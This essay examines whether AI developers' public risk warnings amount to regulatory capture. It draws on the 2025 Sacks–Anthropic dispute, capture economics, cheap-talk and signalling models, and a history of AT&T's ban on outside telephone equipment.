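# Regulatory Capture in AI Safety: When a Developer's Risk Warnings Serve Its Own Interests

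## The accusation that safety warnings serve the companies that make them

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry succeeds in making regulation serve its own interests instead of the public's. Economists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, banks and oil refiners, and in the 2020s critics began to apply it to companies that build artificial intelligence. Several of those companies warn in public that systems like their own may help people make weapons, escape human control or put large numbers of people out of work, and they ask governments for rules. Critics say these warnings advertise the product as powerful, present the company as its only safe custodian, and lead officials to endorse both claims. The companies answer that the danger is real and that staying silent would be worse.

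The dispute mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of their rivals release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Two government bodies test models and so can make a developer's claims about its own models more credible. Britain founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In the United States, the Trump administration turned an earlier safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites this change as proof that a government's goals can differ from safety goals.

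### The exchange of October 2025

The accusation reached the White House in October 2025, in response to a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark had given the speech at a conference in Berkeley, and he published the text in his newsletter on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are alive. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid". His technical evidence was that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of behaving as though it knew what it was, and that AI systems had begun to write parts of the code used to train their successors.

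Clark's requests were modest by comparison. He wanted developers to listen more to labour groups, churches and the public, and he invited people to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan.

On 14 October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder, and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

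A week later the company's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company gave up revenue by refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control.

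Others defended Anthropic. The investor Reid Hoffman called it "one of the good guys", and Fortune (2025) noted that his firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Reed Albergotti, a technology editor at Semafor, wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He offered this as the judgement of a reporter with long experience of corporate spin, which gives it some weight, but it is still an impression that no one can check.

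### The argument, premise by premise

In Sacks's one-sentence accusation, a company frames a threat, presents itself as the safe custodian, and wins official validation, meaning an act by a public body that lends authority to the company's claims about its product. These three steps rest on six premises of different kinds.

1. The company says in public that systems like its own are dangerous (fact).
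2. The danger is smaller, or less certain, than the company says (fact).
3. The company gives the warning because it expects to profit from it (motive).
4. The company presents itself, alone or with a few others, as fit to hold the technology (fact).
5. Because of the warning, a public body issues a rule, a test result, a contract or a briefing that supports the company's account (fact, including a claim about cause).
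6. The company ends up better placed against its rivals, and the public worse off than under some other available policy (effect).

Most disputes about this accusation go wrong by treating a claim about the company's motives, the danger, or the resulting rule as proof of the other two. Smoke alarm makers profit when people fear fire, but fires still kill people. A company that sincerely believes its warnings may obtain a rule that only it can afford to follow, while a rule obtained by a cynical company may protect everyone. The charge of capture can therefore be right even if the danger is as large as the company says, and wrong even if the company exaggerated, because officials may have ignored the exaggeration.

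"Fear-mongering" is a claim that the danger is overstated, "strategy" is a claim about motive, and "regulatory capture" is a claim about effect. Clark's speech shows only that he gave a strong warning. The custodian claim is mostly absent from it, since he asks the public to compel disclosure from companies like his own. That claim is plainer in his exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson, who said Anthropic had several times compared AI to nuclear weapons, which American law forbids private companies to build, and asked why private firms should then build AI for profit. Clark answered that AI was more like a factory producing cars, animals and nuclear weapons at once, and that the real question was how society should govern such factories. His answer takes the existence of the factories for granted, which is what the critics object to in their second step.

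Amodei's statement mostly addresses effect rather than motive. The revenue exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 crushes small companies. His point about customers is weaker, because a company seeking capture would want many startups that build applications on its model and few that train competing general models. To show that Anthropic got on with the administration, Amodei also listed its government work: a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, use on classified networks, and Claude at $1 for federal agencies. A critic could read the same list as official validation, but it doesn't show that officials bought the product because of the warnings, as the causal premise requires. Anthropic's refusal of Chinese business is evidence about motive because it costs the company money, though how much such conduct can prove has to be judged by the tests of sincerity.

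### The economics behind the charge

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article.

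Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, power over substitute and complementary products, and fixed prices. Cash is often the worst choice because every newcomer can claim a share of a subsidy, while control over entry keeps newcomers out. He thought this explained why oil refiners preferred import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, even though a payment of half that amount would have been worth as much to the refiners. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

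Stigler's explanation of how a small group gets such favours from a democracy traces back to the economist Mancur Olson, according to an essay in ProMarket (2021). A few producers with a great deal at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

One of Stigler's cases comes close to the AI dispute because it concerns a rule with a respectable public purpose. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect the roads. Railways were losing freight to trucks at the time. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railways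 less) and where the roads were good. Together these three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. Road quality, the public-interest factor, mattered alongside the lobbies, so the limits reflected both the public interest in protecting roads and the private interests of the railways.

Stigler also observed that regulators often favour small firms, because these firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Present-day accusers tend to leave this out. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest 3.8 percent. An exemption for small AI companies fits that pattern. A later ProMarket essay criticises Stigler's general claim and lists overclaiming as the first of the claim's weaknesses.

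Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, described how moral campaigners can help an industry get rules it wants. He had been surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close for a day. The Baptists give legislators a cause they can defend in public, and the bootleggers back it with money. According to the Cato Institute, Yandle later concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

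The theory allows the Baptists to be sincere, to be right about drink, and to have no contact with the bootleggers. In Yandle's example the two groups are separate, and they remain separate when the R Street Institute, a think tank wary of regulation, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The charge against Anthropic puts both roles in one company, and sometimes in one person, so it is no longer possible to tell from who supports a rule why they support it.

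*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that it must itself obey. A firm can hurt competitors by cutting its own prices until they give up, which is expensive, or by raising their costs. Suppose a rule adds $2 to the cost of each unit that small producers make and $1 to each unit from the dominant firm, and the market price then rises by $1.50. The dominant firm makes 50 cents more per unit, so it gains unless it loses too many sales. According to Hviid and Olczak's summary of the argument in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, this method works without driving anyone out of business and can be profitable immediately.

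Safety rules for AI usually impose a different sort of cost. Take a compulsory audit at $5 million a year, whatever the size of the company:

| Annual revenue | Audit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $10 million | 50% |

Relative to revenue, the smallest company's burden is 5,000 times the largest company's. The largest would recover its outlay if reduced competition raised its profit by one ten-thousandth of its revenue. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million removes the heaviest burdens, but a company just above that threshold still bears 100 times the burden of the largest.

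People who use this example seldom mention its limits. As Hviid and Olczak note, Salop and Scheffman's model dealt with costs that rise with output. A fixed fee does not raise the cost of each additional sale, so a small rival that survives has little reason to raise its prices, and the large company gains mainly if rivals quit or never start. A critic therefore has to show that rivals left the market or that the rule deterred others from entering. Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what a company can afford, because a young laboratory may have hardly any income but billions from investors.

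A rule that favours large firms can still be a good one. Conversable Economist (2022) reports the view of Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, that requirements to prove new drugs safe and effective may benefit health on balance and still favour established companies, which can afford the expense more easily than small innovators. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* likewise treats the compliance "moat" around large AI laboratories as something that can arise unintentionally.

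### What it takes to show capture

If large firms gain from good rules as well as bad ones, their gain alone cannot prove capture. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, made this point in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a volume they edited. They argued that scholars diagnosed capture too readily, and proposed a stricter standard. Under it, an accuser must give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to plausibly cause it. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the rule still helps the public but less than it should.

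Sacks's post falls well short of this. He alleges intent and names a harm to startups, but he doesn't say which rule the public needed instead. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence of action by the industry. Whether the law departs from the public interest depends on what one thinks a company should have to disclose about a dangerous product, which in turn depends on how dangerous the product is.

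An industry can also use its influence to get weak rules, or none, which Carpenter called corrosive capture. In the opposite version, which Sacks described, incumbents obtain rules that keep others out, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) speaks of companies that "convert public fears into private moats". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attacks the case for deregulation, and quotes OpenAI's warning that rules could drive development to laxer jurisdictions and "undermine our national security". That warning also came from a company with money at stake. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal standard to replace them. Anthropic opposed it, although a company that sought only to escape regulation would have had reason to welcome it. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

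*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a developer that builds a base model and a second company that adapts it for some use. In this setup, a badly designed minimum standard can lower overall safety because the developer relies on the safety work that the law requires of the second company. This is a game-theory result, not evidence of what any company has done. But it means that a developer could sincerely praise "regulation" and profit from a version that leaves the public less safe.

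AI may be unusually exposed to regulatory capture. Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that the field has "enormous potential" for it, and *Law Proofing the Future* credits him with three reasons: the technology changes fast, the industry knows far more about it than its regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. A legislator who wants to know what the newest model can do must rely largely on the company that trained it, and that company can choose which dangers to describe. Metcalf worries that captured safety rules would cause injustice as well as economic damage, and he criticizes the remedies others have proposed.

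His argument establishes a risk, but each case still needs its own evidence. The information gap also means that if a model became dangerous, its developer would probably know first. A government that discounted every warning from an interested party would therefore lose some of its best information.

### Who makes the charge

The accusers want very different things. Sacks, who wanted fewer state laws, spoke as both a government official and an investor, and Gizmodo pointed out that he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. An industry that would rather have no rules can use accusations of regulatory capture to serve its own interests. An accuser's interests deserve the same scrutiny as a developer's, though they don't determine whether the accusation is right.

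Advocates of open-weight models fear rules that would restrict the publication of weights. On X in October 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, and warned that a few companies would control AI if the effort succeeded. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time, so such rules would have harmed it directly.

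Critics concerned with present harms object to the warnings' focus on extinction risk. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, argues that official interest in that risk ended up tying governments more closely to the companies. It observes that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry, and that firms such as Scale AI helped the British and American safety institutes set their testing standards. Meanwhile, faulty and discriminatory systems were already hurting people. These critics want more regulation than Sacks does, and they want it to cover different things. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab, who used press reports to catalogue industry influence on AI policy, treat that influence as a threat to the rule of law.

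Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who think the danger is real. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepted that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but still called the company's mission hypocritical. In Shapira's view, a company that warns of catastrophe and keeps building makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build. Exempting startups would not answer this complaint, because he objects to Anthropic building the technology at all.

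## How to tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one

Albergotti's judgement that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" would, if he is right, answer only one version of the charge. People can mean every word of a warning and still hold the belief partly because it pays them to. That leaves three hypotheses about any warner:

- Sincerity: the warner believes the warning and would give it even at a loss.
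- Strategy: the warner doesn't believe the warning and gives it for gain.
- Shaped belief: the warner believes the warning, but self-interest has shaped the belief or selected which believers prosper.

An engineer whose salary, shares and friendships all depend on one laboratory will find it easy to accept that AI is dangerous and that her laboratory is the right one to handle it. Selection can produce the same result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that, of ninety researchers, thirty think advanced AI is safe, thirty think it is so dangerous that nobody should build it, and thirty think it is dangerous but want careful people to build it first. The second group will not found AI companies, so every founder who warns of danger will also believe that a careful company should go ahead. The public will then hear from the industry only warnings that allow the industry to continue, even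 though none of the founders has lied.

Writers on capture have described similar processes among officials and academics. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", the legal scholar James Kwak's term for regulators absorbing an industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, extended the worry to universities and cited evidence from the economist Luigi Zingales that business interests had influenced economists too much. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that capture need not be corrupt. These accounts make it plausible that beliefs inside an AI company are shaped in similar ways, but none of them measures how the people there came to their views.

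Shaped belief is the hardest of the three hypotheses to test. A strategic warner may leave a cynical memo or refuse to pay for precautions, but someone whose interests have shaped a real belief will write the same emails as a sincere person, say the same things to friends and make many of the same sacrifices. The two differ in what they would believe if they stood to profit from the opposite view, which nobody can observe directly. Outsiders get indirect evidence only when interests change, for instance when a company loses its lead or a rule it requested begins to hurt it. If the company then becomes less worried, shaped belief looks more likely, though new evidence could also have changed its mind.

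Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture requires that an industry "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. This excludes a developer that honestly thinks its favoured rule serves the public, even if the public loses as much as it would if the developer were insincere. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some cases.

A developer's motive for issuing a warning doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Carpenter and Moss quote a character of the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." If investigators proved that a developer had invented its warning, the public would lose one reason to believe in the danger but would gain no evidence that the model was safe. Sincerity doesn't prove the danger is real either, because sincere people are often wrong.

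### What an interested party can convey by talking

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver, and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In this model, the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver can learn more when the two parties' preferences are closer.

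A developer that wants stricter rules than an official does can't credibly report the exact danger it sees. Suppose the danger from a model falls on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The official wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants, but the developer wants it 10 points stricter because strict rules hurt its rivals more. A developer that saw a danger of 40 would say 50. The official would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then say 60.

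A cruder report can still be believable, such as one that says only whether the danger is below 30 ("low") or above 30 ("high"). The official sets strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A developer that sees a danger of exactly 30 wants strictness of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one word to the other. Below 30 it does better by saying "low", and above 30 by saying "high". With a 10-point difference in preferences, no report with more than two grades is believable. A 2-point difference would allow up to five grades, and with a difference of 25 points or more the official would learn nothing from the report.

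"Low" is more informative than "high" because it narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, while "high" leaves a range of 70. A company that profits from alarm therefore gives more precise reassurances than warnings. If the developer instead wanted rules 10 points weaker than the danger warranted, the dividing line would move to 70 and its warnings would be more precise. So before discounting a warning, it is necessary to know whether the developer gains from stricter or weaker rules. A developer that fears delay and liability more than it values a barrier against rivals deserves more credit when it warns of danger.

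According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender and receiver with identical interests can share everything, while talk between parties with exactly opposed interests is worth no more to either than babble. Most real relationships fall between these extremes. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads to good outcomes. For the same reason, a company's warning can't be dismissed just because it is "only words."

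An AI developer also has several audiences. Farrell and Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* showed that a second audience can make a speaker's claims to the first either more or less credible. Exaggerating danger to officials costs a developer money if it frightens investors and insurers, but brings in money as well as influence if investors take danger as a sign that the technology is powerful.

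### Conduct that a cynic would find too expensive

A developer can make its warning more credible by giving something up. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence used the example of education to show when such a sacrifice is informative. He imagined an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from less productive ones. A productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less productive worker 1. Each unit of education costs the productive worker 0.5 and the less productive worker 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

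Suppose "enough" means 1.5 units of education. A productive worker spends 0.75 to gain an extra 1 in wages, so studying is worthwhile. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, and so doesn't study. The employer's belief that educated applicants are productive is therefore correct, even though in this example the education has taught them nothing useful. If the employer asked for only 0.8 units, everyone would study and it could no longer tell applicants apart, while nobody would study if it asked for more than 2.

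The signal works because its cost differs between the two kinds of worker, whatever the absolute cost. A company that spends $100 million on safety research reveals little about its sincerity if a cynical company would have spent the same sum to attract staff and please regulators. A costly signal here means conduct that a sincere party would find worth the cost and an insincere one would not.

Side benefits can destroy such a signal. Spence notes in a footnote that education may bring other returns, such as status, and that these should be added to the wage. Suppose a diploma gives its holder status worth 0.6. The less productive worker can now gain 1.6 by spending 1.5, so he enrols. The employer can no longer tell applicants apart, even though education costs the same as before.

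Publicity can also make a company's decision to withhold a model a less reliable sign of sincere concern. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends studying both a signal's literal meaning and the meaning it acquires through a community's use. If customers learn to treat "too dangerous to release" as the mark of the best product on the market, companies that don't fear their models will start to withhold them too.

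But reputation can give developers a reason to warn honestly. Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to try to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers make claims about their models many times a year, so a record of false alarms could damage their credibility. This only deters exaggeration if someone keeps the record and the warnings are specific enough to be proved false.

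A sincere company can be left with no way to prove its sincerity if observers discount every sacrifice it makes. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of international politics, lists war among the bad outcomes that can follow when parties cannot send credible signals. In AI, the comparable outcome would be officials ignoring a true warning.

### How far one piece of evidence should move an observer

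Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can quantify these points. It is easiest to use with odds. The observer multiplies the odds that a company is sincere rather than strategic by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the company is sincere divided by its probability if the company is strategic, to get the revised odds. The figures below are illustrative and leave shaped belief aside for now. The observer starts at even odds, a 50 percent probability of sincerity.

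| What the company does | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a speech about danger | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Forgoes a product launch, with no publicity | 40% | 20% | 2 | 67% |
| Forgoes a launch and gains some publicity | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 57% |
| Forgoes a launch and gains publicity worth more than the lost sales | 40% | 40% | 1 | 50% |

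The speech shouldn't change the observer's estimate of the company's sincerity in either direction, because a strategic company would have been just as likely to give it. A sincere company is twice as likely to forgo the launch, so that decision raises the odds of sincerity from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of two thirds. As publicity makes forgoing the launch more attractive to a strategic company, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and the probability falls back towards 50 percent.

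The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting probability. A critic who begins with a 20 percent probability of sincerity has odds of 1:4, and a ratio of 2 raises them to 1:2, or 33 percent. The critic and the more trusting observer can agree on how strong the forgone launch is as evidence and still disagree about the company. Multiplying the ratios from several such decisions works only if the decisions are independent. Three independent decisions with a ratio of 2 would raise even odds to 8:1, but three decisions from one publicity plan are closer to a single piece of evidence.

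With shaped belief included again, each of the three hypotheses can be given a starting probability of one third. If a company with a shaped belief forgoes the launch as often as a sincere one, 40 percent of the time, then after a company forgoes the launch the probabilities become 40 percent for sincerity, 20 percent for strategy and 40 percent for shaped belief. The forgone launch is evidence against strategy, but it doesn't help distinguish sincerity from shaped belief.

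Counting incidents has limits for the same reason. The AI Accountability Lab identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases that fit them in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. These cases are useful for understanding how companies seek influence. To infer motive from them, we would also need to know how many would have occurred if the companies had believed everything they said.

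### The six tests

The tests below are ways to find evidence that is noticeably more likely if a warning is sincere than if it is self-serving, or the reverse. Cost, consistency and timing mostly concern motive, verification concerns whether the warning is true, and incidence concerns the effect of the rule. Remedy concerns both motive and effect.

| Test | Under sincerity | Under strategy | Under shaped belief |
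|---|---|---|---|
| Cost: what did the warner give up? | Real losses, including some that win no publicity | Only losses that sales, publicity or rules will repay | Real losses, but seldom the core business |
| Remedy: is the rule the least restrictive that meets the risk, or does it fit the warner's position? | A rule matched to the risk, even if it binds the warner hardest | A rule that fits the warner's position | A rule that fits the warner's position, which the warner honestly thinks best |
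| Consistency: do private papers, lobbying and public words agree over time? | They agree, and still do when interests change | Private papers or lobbying contradict the public words | They agree, but drift together when interests change |
| Verification: do independent parties find the danger? | The warner invites checks and accepts the results | The warner avoids checks or controls them | The warner invites checks but explains away unwelcome results |
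| Incidence: who pays under the rule? | The warner accepts a full share of the burden | Rivals pay more | Rivals pay more, and the warner sees good reasons for it |
| Timing: does the warning follow evidence or a commercial calendar? | It follows evidence | It follows launches, funding rounds and votes | It follows evidence, but convenient evidence gets attention sooner |

The test of cost should count what the warner gave up minus what it gained. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, which becomes expensive only if it breaks its word and someone punishes it. It can spend money upfront that it cannot recover, for example on facilities for testing models. It can commit to costs that fall due over time, such as continuing checks on how data centres use their chips. It can also invest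 in something that may eventually recover its cost, such as a model that is easier to interpret. The last kind is the weakest evidence of motive, since a company with no fears about AI might make the same investment.

A company's sacrifices, or the lack of them, can mislead us about its sincerity. A company may delay a product because it isn't ready, or because it lacks the computing power to serve it, and call the delay a sacrifice. Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms may also earn it goodwill in Washington. A sincere company may refuse to slow down because it thinks less careful rivals would take its place. That argument could be correct, but a company whose beliefs were shaped by its interests would also find it persuasive. Even a ruinous sacrifice shows only how strongly people hold a belief, which may still be false.

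The best test for a strategic warning is whether it matches what the company says in private, because a company that doubts its own warning has probably said so somewhere. But private papers usually come out through lawsuits or leaks, often many years later, so their absence proves little. People within large companies also disagree, and one cynical memo may represent only its writer. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that governed the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railways had captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records one interested observer's prediction and contains no direct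 evidence of what the commission went on to do.

A company that changes its position may have learned something. Readers can assess this by comparing when the position changed with when the evidence and the company's interests changed. If only its interests had changed, the new position is more likely to be either a strategy or a belief shaped by those interests.

The timing of a warning is weaker evidence of self-interest than critics tend to assume. Developers test a new model shortly before releasing it, so a warning based on fresh evidence will often coincide with a launch. Warnings can also fall close to commercial events by chance. Suppose a company has eight launches, funding rounds or large contracts a year, and a critic suspects any warning issued within two weeks before or after one. If those periods don't overlap, they cover 32 weeks of the year, so about six in ten warnings would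 look suspicious even if the company chose its dates at random. Timing is better evidence when a company held a warning back until it was useful, which suggests self-interest, or gave it when it had nothing to sell, which suggests sincerity.

The test of remedy compares the rule a company wants with other rules that would address the same danger. Suppose a developer warns that AI models could help amateurs make a pathogen. Lawmakers could require every sufficiently capable model to pass a test for that ability, whoever trained it, or they could require a licence that only companies with large security departments can obtain. If the developer asks for the licence, it should explain what the test would miss. It may have a good answer, because testers can overlook an ability and nobody can recall model weights after publication. How restrictive a rule should be therefore depends on how large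 and reversible the danger is, and people who disagree about the danger will disagree about the remedy.

Capture scholars face the same difficulty when they try to define the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that they could define it by the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works reasonably well for an agency that has drifted from its instructions, but it helps less when the argument is about what a new statute should contain, as it often is with AI. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter also warns that a rule may match an industry's wishes because its interests and the public's happen to coincide.

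Checking which firms a rule burdens most is the easiest test to run and the easiest to abuse. A firm has a reason to support a rule that raises its rivals' costs, but nearly every rule costs some firms more than others. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's observation that a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed", and they criticise two studies on these grounds. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace-safety and environmental rules had weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in southern states, and called the result predation. In 1992 W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms already complying with limits on cotton dust had stopped asking for changes, and presumed that they valued the barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many obstacles to changing American law or broad public support could also explain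 why such rules last.

Who bears a rule's costs is more informative when considered alongside how well the rule reduces the danger. If two rules would reduce the danger equally and a company campaigns for the one that costs its rivals more, the danger can't explain its choice. Existing law needs the same scrutiny as new proposals because, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

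A warning is more credible when outsiders can verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which people can lie freely with models of verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but cannot lie. In the second kind, listeners have reason to treat silence as bad news. A developer that announces an alarming ability in its AI system and then refuses outside testing invites the same suspicion, unless it can show that the test would spread dangerous knowledge.

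Independent testers can still get the wrong answer. They may depend on the developer for access, money or technical help, and they may fail to draw out an ability the model has. A test can confirm that a model finds flaws in software without establishing how much damage criminals would do with that model, and no test of today's models can settle whether a warning about systems that nobody has built is right. A confirmed warning may also have been insincere, because a company can claim more than it believes and turn out to be right.

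## AT&T and the claim that outside equipment would harm the telephone network

For decades the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) warned that other manufacturers' equipment could harm the telephone network. In 1970 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences confirmed that it could. A jury later found that AT&T had still acted in bad faith when it opposed rules that would have let competitors connect safely.

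AT&T had a monopoly on long-distance service, and on local service in areas with more than 80 percent of the country's telephones. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the telephones. After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired, AT&T kept rivals out of the equipment business by forbidding customers to attach anything it had not supplied and cutting off those who disobeyed, according to *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit in a competitor's lawsuit. The ban on "foreign attachments" was part of AT&T's tariffs, the prices and conditions it filed with regulators. State regulators accepted the ban, as did the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) after 1934, because every telephone sends electrical signals into a shared network.

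### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

The ban covered even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup with no electrical function that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. Telephone companies told sellers and users that the tariffs forbade it, and some distributors stopped selling it. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) addresses misunderstandings about the procedure that followed. The small company itself brought the complaint in December 1948.

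The FCC took seven years to refuse it. The commissioners dismissed AT&T's only claim of a physical effect, that the clumsy attachment would leave more telephones off the hook, as "largely conjectural". But they found that a user who pressed the cup to the face for full privacy sounded up to 13 decibels fainter and somewhat distorted to the listener, and they counted this as harm to the telephone system.

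In *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit reversed the FCC. AT&T accepted that customers could cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice in much the same way as the Hush-A-Phone, and neither affected anyone outside the conversation. The judges held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". They added in a footnote that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while its rivals had to wait for permission, which "seems inherently unfair". The FCC had endorsed a claim of public harm that its own findings didn't support.

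In 1957 the FCC told AT&T to allow any device that did not injure its staff, its facilities, its service or the public. AT&T rewrote its tariff, but still banned devices that joined its network to another communications system. The ban covered the Carterfone, which let someone on an ordinary telephone talk to someone on a mobile radio. The operator at the radio's base station laid a telephone handset in a cradle, which passed the conversation between the telephone and the radio without a direct electrical connection. The Texan inventor Thomas Carter began selling the device in 1959 and had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966.

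By then the FCC wanted better evidence. According to Peter Temin, FCC official Bernard Strassburg required AT&T to explain how the Carterfone would damage the network, not just how it might inconvenience its users. The FCC's hearing examiner found one trivial incident, but he favoured keeping the general ban on outside equipment because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the commissioners rejected his recommendation and struck down the ban because it kept out harmless devices along with harmful ones. They invited the telephone companies to propose technical standards in its place.

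### The protective connecting arrangement

In October 1968, AT&T filed tariffs that would let customers connect other makers' equipment only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T would supply, install and maintain at the customer's expense. The box usually combined a protective circuit with a unit that sent the dialling signals, which the customer's own equipment could often send already. The FCC let the tariffs take effect that December but said that it was not approving them.

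The device cost about $6 a month, while AT&T rented out a home telephone for about $1.25. A household that owned its telephone would therefore have paid nearly five times the rental to connect it. Litton, a competitor, claimed that the device added 18 to 35 percent to the cost of its key systems (small office sets with a button for each line) and 8 to 20 percent to the cost of its PBXs (switchboards for larger businesses). AT&T collected the charge, which rose with its competitors' sales, as in Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs.

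AT&T didn't require a protective device for equipment it supplied itself. Two hotels in Atlanta had the same brand of PBX, so any danger to the network would have been the same. The hotel that leased its PBX from AT&T, which had bought it from the manufacturer, didn't need a protective device, but the hotel that bought directly from the manufacturer did.

AT&T also controlled the supply of the device. At one point it missed its delivery dates for 76 percent of requests in New England, by an average of ten days. In 1972 an executive at Ohio Bell, an AT&T subsidiary, asked how the company could "continue to insist" on a device it could not provide. The Academy panel had partly attributed the early delays to sudden demand, a fair explanation for 1970, but the jury in Litton's case thought the continuing shortages were deliberate.

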